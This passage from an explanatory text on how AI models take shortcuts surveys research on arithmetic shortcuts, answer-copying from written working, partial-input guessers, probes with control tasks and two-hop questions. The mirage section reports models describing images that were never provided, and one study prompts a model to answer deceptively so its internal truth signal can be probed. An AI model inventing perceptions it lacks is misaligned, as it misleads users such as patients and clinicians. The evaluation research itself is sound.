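Rules can also fail within the usual range because they ignore part of the question. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch on chains of one to five additions and subtractions modulo 23. A typical question would be "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?" The model had to answer without writing any steps. To prevent it from looking up partial results, the researchers removed test questions that shared their opening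 steps with training questions.

When the steps always came in the order of calculation, the model got 100% of the unseen questions right. It also got 99% right with six steps and nearly 90% with seven, although it had never trained on more than five. Interventions showed that it passed each intermediate result on to the next step. When the researchers prevented tokens from using information from the previous step, the model failed completely.

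The researchers then trained a model on questions with the steps in varying order. It got only 37 to 43% of five-step questions right, and putting the test questions back in order made little difference. It did especially badly when a variable came after a minus sign, as in b = 3 − a. On five-step questions in the normal order, it got 92% right with no such steps, 20% with one, and 3 to 5% with more than one, about the same as chance (1 in 23).

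Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model ignores the variables and adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them. For the question above, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. The order of the steps doesn't matter, because numbers can be added in any order. But if the second step is b = 3 − a, the minus sign applies to everything in a. The right answer is then 3 − 8 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23, while the shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15.

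A variable follows a minus sign in a quarter of the steps after the first, so 0.75⁴ = 32% of five-step questions have no such step. Using the shortcut to solve those and guessing the rest would give about 35%, close to the observed score. For three-step questions the same calculation gives 58%, but the model got 81 to 87% right, so it must have done more than add up the numbers on these shorter chains.

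The model trained on ordered steps did calculate intermediate results, but its method may also be narrow. Each step used the previous step's result, so the model never had to learn to look up a variable by name.

Lin and colleagues saw similar difficulties in four large models from 2024, which they told to answer directly. On three-step questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from nearly 100% when no variables came after minus signs to about 30% when two did. The number of steps can't explain the drop, because GPT-4o scored higher than 30% even on nine-step questions with no variables after minus signs. But the researchers did not examine GPT-4o's internal computations, and a model using another method could have trouble with the same questions.

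### Copying the last number

Models usually do better at arithmetic when they write out their working first, known as chain of thought. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested how small models get from this working to a final answer, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems.

When the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in the working 96 to 97% of the time. This is to be expected, because worked solutions normally end with the result. Liu therefore inserted a wrong number after working that already contained the right answer. Qwen and Llama gave the wrong number as their answer in 87 to 95% of cases. Gemma did so in 12 to 19% of cases, on the questions where Liu could run the test reliably.

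How often the models copied a number in that position depended on the words before it. After a phrase such as "the answer is", Qwen copied the wrong number 89% of the time and Llama 88%. After "Note:", the rates fell to 21% and 34%.

Liu also tested whether the models could have finished the calculation themselves. When Qwen was given correct intermediate steps but a wrong final number, it got 8% of the questions right. When Liu cut off the working before the result, Qwen got 40% right, compared with 11% with no working. So Qwen could complete some of the calculations, most of which needed only one more operation, but it usually copied the wrong final number when it was given one.

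Two larger models copied the wrong number less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 10% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 5 to 32%, depending on the kind of wrong number. This shortcut may therefore be strong only in very small models.

A model that copies a result at the end may still have calculated it earlier, and Liu makes no claim about how the models produce their working. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues studied this working with controlled arithmetic problems and concluded that models calculate the answer step by step as they write.

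This matters for tests that alter the written steps to see whether a model needs them. When Liu corrupted the intermediate numbers but left the correct result in place, Qwen still got 100% right and Llama 99%. Once the correct result was written down, the steps before it had almost no effect on the final answer, but the models may have needed those steps to find the result.

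## Answering without the evidence: guessers that see only part of the question

Researchers can look for shortcuts using only questions and answers. They remove the part of each question that the task is supposed to depend on, such as the picture in a question about a picture, and measure how much accuracy remains. This takes less work than looking inside a network, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal values, which developers often keep private.

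In this test, researchers remove the evidence from each question and leave any cues in place, the reverse of Pfungst's test, which removed the horse's cue. They either train a new model on the shortened questions or give them to an existing model. A model used this way is a partial-input guesser, one kind of baseline guesser. Researchers usually compare its score with the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer.

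### Judging a pair of sentences from one of them

Much of the early work concerned natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, online workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Their instructions included the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

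In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for the majority-class baseline. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises, it labelled 52 to 54% correctly, compared with a baseline of 35%.

The workers had left cues in their wording. Words such as "nobody" and "never" suggested contradiction, and so did "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggested entailment, perhaps because workers copied the example in the instructions. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, since workers often added a reason or purpose.

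Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. Their guesser beat the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common label, on six of them, including SNLI, where the guesser scored 69%. On one of the other four, both scored 85%. On a dataset about the roles of people and things in a sentence, the guesser scored 87%, beating the best published result of 81%.

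### Whether the full model uses the cue

A guesser's success shows that a cue exists, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses it. The guesser is a different model, and it had nothing else to learn from.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to settle this by splitting the SNLI test set into the questions their guesser got right and the ones it got wrong. Three leading models of the time, which read both sentences, scored 92 to 93% on the first group and 69 to 73% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. But a model that used only those cues would have repeated the guesser's mistakes and scored close to zero on the second group, so the models must also have used the premise.

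Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% when trained on hypotheses alone. They took 300 questions that probably contained cues and rewrote each premise so that the right label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, she was walking an ox in a green field, and in the new one, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara.

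A model that ignored the premise would have kept the old label and got every edited question wrong. RoBERTa got 73% right. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment, and highest, at 90%, when it changed from contradiction to entailment. So it used the premise most of the time, though the paper's title slightly overstates this. The cues may explain some of the drop from 91% to 73%, but the edited questions may also have been harder.

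Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from another pair, which almost always makes "neutral" the right label. A model that still answers "entailment" or "contradiction" has probably ignored the premise. They ran this and similar swaps on ten datasets and found that reliance on one part of the input varied with the task and the data. GPT-3 changed its answers less often when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its test accuracy rose. However, an unrelated premise is easy to spot, so a model can pass this test without reading the premise closely.

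### Cues that need both parts

Guessers can also miss cues. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this with a dataset in which they added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two words reveal the label only in combination.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
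| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so knowing one code word doesn't help predict the answer. Guessers that see only the premise or only the hypothesis can't use the code, but a model that sees both can score 100% by learning these nine combinations, without understanding either sentence.

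Feng and colleagues found a weaker cue of this kind in SNLI itself. A guesser built on the language model BERT answered 70.1% of questions correctly from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it solved 15% of the questions it had previously got wrong. For example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the only word it saw from the premise was "camera", apparently because children who face a camera in these captions are usually smiling.

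Dataset builders sometimes use guessers as filters, for example to remove guessable two-step questions. These filters have the same problem. For SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, the builders selected wrong answers that fooled a set of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Filtering can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

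### Choosing an answer without the question

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can remove the question and leave only the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models this way on three benchmarks. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Meta's LLaMA-2 did best, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. People wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may give the answer away.

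The researchers tested three explanations. To check for memorisation, they showed the models the question but left the options blank or made all four identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. Next, the researchers had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, benchmarks of science and general knowledge, the models did worse than when they saw all the options together, so comparing the options must have helped.

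Finally, the researchers had the models make up a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC, LLaMA-2 made up an answerable question and chose the right option in 43 cases. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original.

Reconstructing a missing question is an odd kind of shortcut because it takes knowledge and reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined this in twelve newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without the questions. In a sample of 180 written explanations from three models, some choices rested on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or inferred the question. On ARC, the inferred question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model chose correctly and 9%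 of cases where it chose incorrectly.

The researchers conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw. The explanations passed three standard checks but may not reflect how the models really chose their answers. Even if the explanations are accurate, a high score on such a benchmark can't show that a model read the question.

Comparisons between models could also be misleading if some exploit the answer options more than others. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) collected 820 commonsense questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different right answers, so a model that ignores the questions can do no better than chance. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the original questions. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which models exploit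 the options best, though all of them may still gain about equally from doing so.

### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models that take both text and images. They first sent the models 200 questions about images without attaching any. Every model they tested, including GPT-5, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered more than 60% of the time on average as if it could see the image, with no sign of doubt. The paper calls this a mirage. For example, GPT-5 wrote a normal report on a chest X-ray that did not exist, and Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a stroke from a non-existent brain scan.

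They then gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA), and three are general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). They define a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with the images

A model that gets 60% right with the images and 45% without them has a mirage score of 45/60 = 0.75, and the images add 15 percentage points. The four models averaged between 0.70 and 0.80. Benchmark averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

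The mirage score is not corrected for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that answers perfectly with the images and guesses at random without them would score 0.5. All the VQA-RAD questions in this study were yes-or-no, so lucky guesses account for part of VQA-RAD's high score.

For three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each model got right without images, which lets us calculate individual mirage scores. The last column shows accuracy with images after a cleaning procedure that removes guessable questions.

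| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 52.3% |
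| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them, which would put every mirage score above 0.5. But two of Gemini-3-Pro's scores are below 0.5, meaning the images more than doubled its accuracy on those benchmarks. Perhaps this is because the counts come from separate runs.

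MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve. Three models still answered 45 to 50% of the remaining questions correctly without images, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Such a filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering can guess.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention it. Asking a model to guess can therefore lead researchers to underestimate how many questions it could answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present, but they did not examine its internal computations.

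One experiment tested how far text cues alone could go. A small text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every large image-reading model in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, but the result shows that a top score on this benchmark is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

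### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing a group of models. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then discard every question that at least one model got right, and test all the models on the rest with images. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 74 to 77% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks.

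That doesn't mean three quarters of the questions contain cues. Suppose a four-option benchmark has no cues and three models guess independently. Each would miss about 75% of the questions, so all three would miss only about 42% (0.75³), and B-Clean would discard the other 58%.

The accuracies after cleaning are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 got 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, less than the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Cleaning had removed every question the model had guessed correctly from the text, so when the image doesn't help and the model falls back on the same guess, that guess is now always wrong. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating these figures as absolute scores or comparing them with those of models outside the group. Two pairs of models switched places in the ranking after cleaning, but the models in each pair ended up only one or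 two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer.

Asadi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators routinely test models with each type of input removed, report the difference the images make, and use private or regularly updated benchmarks. They do not claim that models never use images.

### When the image is present

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when given one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes on the internal values of two open models to try to detect whether the models were using the image they were given. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said it needed an image when none was provided. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they paired rewordings of the same question about the same image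 whose answers had received different labels.

Simple probes identified the label in 57 to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right in 45 to 67% of cases, in one case only about a percentage point below the probe. Probes that compared the internal values with and without the image reached 71 to 97%, but the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, which may account for part of that accuracy.

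The labels may be wrong. A model that would guess "normal" without seeing an X-ray might also use the image to reach that answer. This rule would still label the answer mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and their evidence is correlational. They hypothesise that some mirages come from the text alone and others from a false image that the model represents internally.

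### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models are trained. Reading the image can lower the average loss by at most the information the image adds to the question, H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, with or without the image V. For a yes-or-no question, an image that settles the answer lowers the loss by 0.69 if both answers are equally likely from the text, but by only 0.06 if the text already makes one answer 99% likely. Training examples also rarely include a missing or wrong image, so models don't learn how to respond to one.

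The researchers therefore trained models on each question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. The models had to answer when shown the right image and decline when shown any of the others. An earlier training stage, which taught the models to match questions with the right images, did not reduce mirages by itself.

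The tests covered ten models, some trained more than once, and used 1,000 held-out questions. The share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown | Result measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different field | mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
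| Right | model declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A wrong image from the same field is the hardest to reject, because the model has to recognise what that particular image shows. The drawback is that the model also declines some questions it should answer, and how often this happened varied a lot between runs. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 3%, but the model declined 44% of the questions that came with the right image.

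The training had to include blank and wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unanswerable questions about the right image, it still produced mirages for 77% of blank or wrong images. Training only on questions with the right image raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%.

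## Reading grammar from a network: probes and control tasks

Several of the studies above used probes to read a property from a network's activations (its internal values). Like the network, a probe learns from examples, so it too can be right for the wrong reason. Researchers have examined this problem most closely for grammar, where they use probes to find out what language networks learn about parts of speech.

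The word "walks" is a verb in "she walks home" and a noun in "they took long walks". A probe that labels both correctly from the activations for "walks" must be using information about the context. But most English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that had only memorised a label for each word would also score well.

### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise such a table. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language network with two layers that combine each word with its context. Their sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech labels. The method has four steps.

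1. Train a probe on the real labels and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Give each word in the vocabulary a random label, keeping common labels common. If "walks" happens to become a preposition, it counts as a preposition wherever it appears.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, but with the random labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences and subtract this from the accuracy on the real labels.

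The random labels are the control task, and the difference in step 4 is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising a label for each. The memorised labels also work on held-out sentences, because most of the words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences.

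Suppose the held-out sentences contain 100 words, all of which also occurred in training. Ninety are words whose part of speech never changes. The other ten are all "walks", used six times as a noun and four times as a verb. In the control task, the most common random label is right for 15 of the 100 words.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises a label for each word | 96% | 100% | −4 |
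| Reads grammar but cannot recognise words | 100% | about 15% | about 85 |
| Can do both | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The memorising probe labels "walks" a noun every time and makes only four mistakes on the real task, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that a probe reads grammar. A probe that can both read grammar and memorise has a selectivity of zero, so low selectivity isn't evidence that a probe doesn't read grammar. The ten occurrences of "walks" distinguish these two probes better, as a shifted test would, because the memorising probe gets only 60% of them right.

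### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, with probes that have a hidden layer of neurons. These are their results for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

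The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. On the control task, the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task could reflect memorisation. Reducing the hidden layer to ten neurons made memorising harder and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common method of discouraging memorisation by randomly switching off values during training, did not reliably help.

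They then used the same linear probe on different activations. For comparison, they included a network whose context layers had random weights but still received ELMo's trained word representations.

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

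Probes label parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, where they barely beat probes on the untrained network. This could mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can recognise words more easily in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and use them to guess the label. The second layer gives less of this help, so a probe that still gets 96.6% right there probably depends more on what the network computed from context.

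Probes on the untrained network are selective even though its context layers learned nothing. One likely reason is that trained word representations tend to be similar for words used in similar ways. Nouns are then close to other nouns, so a mapping from words to real labels is easier to learn than a mapping to random ones. If this is the reason, a probe can be fairly selective while using little more than the word itself.

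### The case against control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a probe that reads grammar and one that learns the task. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's label before seeing any activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations contain about the label, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

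Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of this argument, which is that a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about the network. If a network produces different activations for every sentence, someone could in principle work out the sentence from its activations, so the activations must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

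They also object to the control task because it gives each word a single label. This removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, and a lookup table with no trained weights can solve the control task. And they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising, since people memorise much of what they know about words.

Their alternative compares the network's activations with a representation of the word alone. For English, the uncertainty about the label is 3.61 bits at first. It falls to 0.39 bits given a word's representation in fastText, which ignores context, and to 0.23 bits given the activations of BERT, which uses context. The gain from context is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages they tested. For Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

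In theory, BERT can't do worse, because its activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data. So even their measurements depend on how easily a probe can extract the information, as well as on how much there is. They acknowledge this and call for a precise definition of ease of extraction.

Most researchers who use probes seem to want to measure how easily information can be extracted, not just whether it is present. An encrypted sentence contains the same information as the original, but encrypting a sentence doesn't analyse its grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one attempt to define ease of extraction, which Voita and Titov published in 2020. Their method scores a probe on its complexity as well as its accuracy, so a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler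 probe can extract it.

### Control accuracy depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, because the random labels are not in the network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 by training probes on the original network and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a learned prompt, which is a series of trained vectors placed before the sentence so that GPT-2 itself produces the label.

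| Probe | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. When GPT-2's weights were randomised, it fell for all three methods, and for the learned prompt it fell almost to the 6.6% expected from always giving the most common label. The control labels are random, but a probe must recognise the word to use them, and some activations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang had already relied on this to explain the two ELMo layers.

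The two ways of judging a probe also give conflicting results here. The learned prompt has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it is the best at memorising. But it learned almost nothing from the network with random weights, which suggests that it can do little without what GPT-2 learned in training.

Selectivity is therefore not a reliable way to rank probes, but the control task is still useful as a baseline because it measures how much a probe can memorise from a set of activations. If a probe scores nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy is not evidence of grammar. Researchers can then test probes on an untrained network and on representations of single words, and separately score words such as "walks", which can be a noun or a verb.

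### Controls that match the suspected cue

Researchers still use random word labels when probing for grammar. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used them to track parts of speech and other properties during the training of two Pythia models. For properties of word pairs, such as how often one word follows another, they gave each pair its own random value, because a probe could memorise pairs too.

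For other properties, a probe may rely on a cue other than the identity of the word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded a model's internal states as it wrote out its working. They labelled each state by whether copying it into a run without working produced the right answer, and used a linear probe to predict this label from the state. But states from early in the working succeeded more often than later ones, so the probe could have done well by estimating each state's position and predicting the success rate for that position.

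Mehrafarin and Konstas built two control tasks around position. In one, all states at the same position get the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising positions. In the other, they shuffle the real labels among the states at each position. If 40 of 100 states at the fifth position were labelled successes, 40 still are after the shuffle, but they are now a random 40. A probe can then use only the success rate at each position.

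A probe's score is how often it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for the random label at each position and 0.552 for the shuffled labels. Position therefore explains only a small part of the probe's success. But some questions may be easier than others, and the high selectivity can't rule out that the probe detects easy questions, because such a probe would also do well on the real labels and badly on both control tasks.

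*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses probes to predict categories of meaning and controls for several cues at once. The researchers shuffle labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so a probe that relies on these features does about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. They also train a baseline on such features alone.

Shuffling all the labels without regard to any cue is a much weaker control. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models sorted activations into three classes with 69 to 91% accuracy, which dropped to chance (33%) after the labels were shuffled. But no probe can predict completely random labels on new examples, whatever it relied on with the real labels. This drop can show that the test has no leak, but not whether the probe uses the intended property or a shortcut.

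### Readable does not mean used

Even if a probe reads what the researchers intended, the network may not use that information. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or the network may use another copy of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could often identify a concept's broader category from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but changing the activations along the directions found had little effect on the words the model predicted.

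How much a model's training loss depends on a property can also vary while the property remains readable by a probe. Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive this loss was to changes along the directions a probe used. For parts of speech in Pythia-1B, the sensitivity peaked early in training and then declined, although the probe's selectivity rose and levelled off.

A common way to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds is to delete the direction the probe reads and check whether the network's answers get worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a small example to explain why this can mislead. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no value in two places, and the probe reads the first. Deleting the first copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the network uses the second copy, its answers don't change, and it would be wrong to conclude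 that the network doesn't need the value. If the network uses the first copy, its answers get worse even though the value is still available.

Jiang found that this happens in practice. The experiments used small networks that track a property of a sequence as they read it, such as how many brackets are open or whether the number of ones so far is odd. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In a transformer that tracked brackets, both probes were 100% accurate. In a Mamba network that tracked whether the number of ones was odd, accuracy went from 98.7% with the old probe to 98.8% with the new one.

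Deleting one direction still reduced the transformer's accuracy on brackets by nearly a third, while deleting comparable random directions barely reduced it. This is good evidence that the network used that direction, but it doesn't show what would happen without the information.

To remove more of it, Jiang deleted a direction, trained a new probe, deleted that probe's direction too, and repeated the process. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, in 2020. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used it in 2021 to measure how the deletion changes a model's behaviour, a test called amnesic probing. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

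The results reversed the conclusion for two tasks, odd-or-even and keeping track of the order of three items. Deleting one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, compared with at most 4% for random directions. The information had seemed unnecessary only because so much of it was left after one direction was deleted.

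One Mamba network that tracked odd and even was an exception. Deleting 23 directions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51%, about chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have used a form of the information that linear probes can't read. In many other runs, some information was still readable after Jiang had deleted 100 directions, the limit, so complete deletion might have reduced those networks' accuracy even more.

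In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a probe for truth in the model. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and compared the 100 that the probe weighted most heavily with the 100 that most affected the answer. Only 12 features were in both groups.

Removing features shared by both groups changed 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. They had also selected the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, so some of the gap was to be expected. The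 more useful result is that many features the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers.

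## Two-step factual questions: removing the ways to guess

Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? Someone who works it out recalls that she was born in 1984, then that the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. The year links the two facts, but the question doesn't mention it. Neither fact gives the answer alone.

Researchers call this a two-hop question. Many want to know whether a language model can find the bridge internally when it has to answer without writing "1984" first. They can't see the bridge in the output, so they have to rule out other ways of reaching "the United States".

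A model could guess the United States by association, because Johansson is American and her name often appears with the country's in training text. It could also guess the most likely answer whoever the person is, since the United States has hosted 4 of the 30 Summer Games held up to 2024, more than any other country. Both methods would fail if the question were about Macaulay Culkin. He is also American, but he was born in 1980, when the Games were in Moscow, so the right answer is the Soviet Union.

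### Filtering real facts

The researchers who posed the Johansson question in November 2024 started from a large set of two-step questions about real facts and filtered out the suspicious ones, rather than swapping names by hand.

They first dropped questions whose two ends (here, Johansson and the United States) appeared in the same document. They had no access to the models' own training data, so they searched large public collections of training text instead. The Johansson question would almost certainly be dropped. This filter can remove questions unnecessarily, because two unrelated names can appear in the same long document. It can also miss questions it should remove, because a model may have learned the answer from a document that isn't in the public collections.

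They also dropped questions a model could answer from only part of the text, much like the partial-input tests on sentence pairs. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) gives an example of this check with the question "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" Removing the name of Harper, a former Canadian prime minister, leaves a question a model can only guess at. Removing "the country of citizenship of" leaves "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?" A model that answers "Ottawa" to either version may not need the step through Canada.

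Finally, models sometimes write out a step even when told to answer directly. If a response mentions 1984 before it gives the country, the model has done the first step in text, so the researchers excluded such answers.

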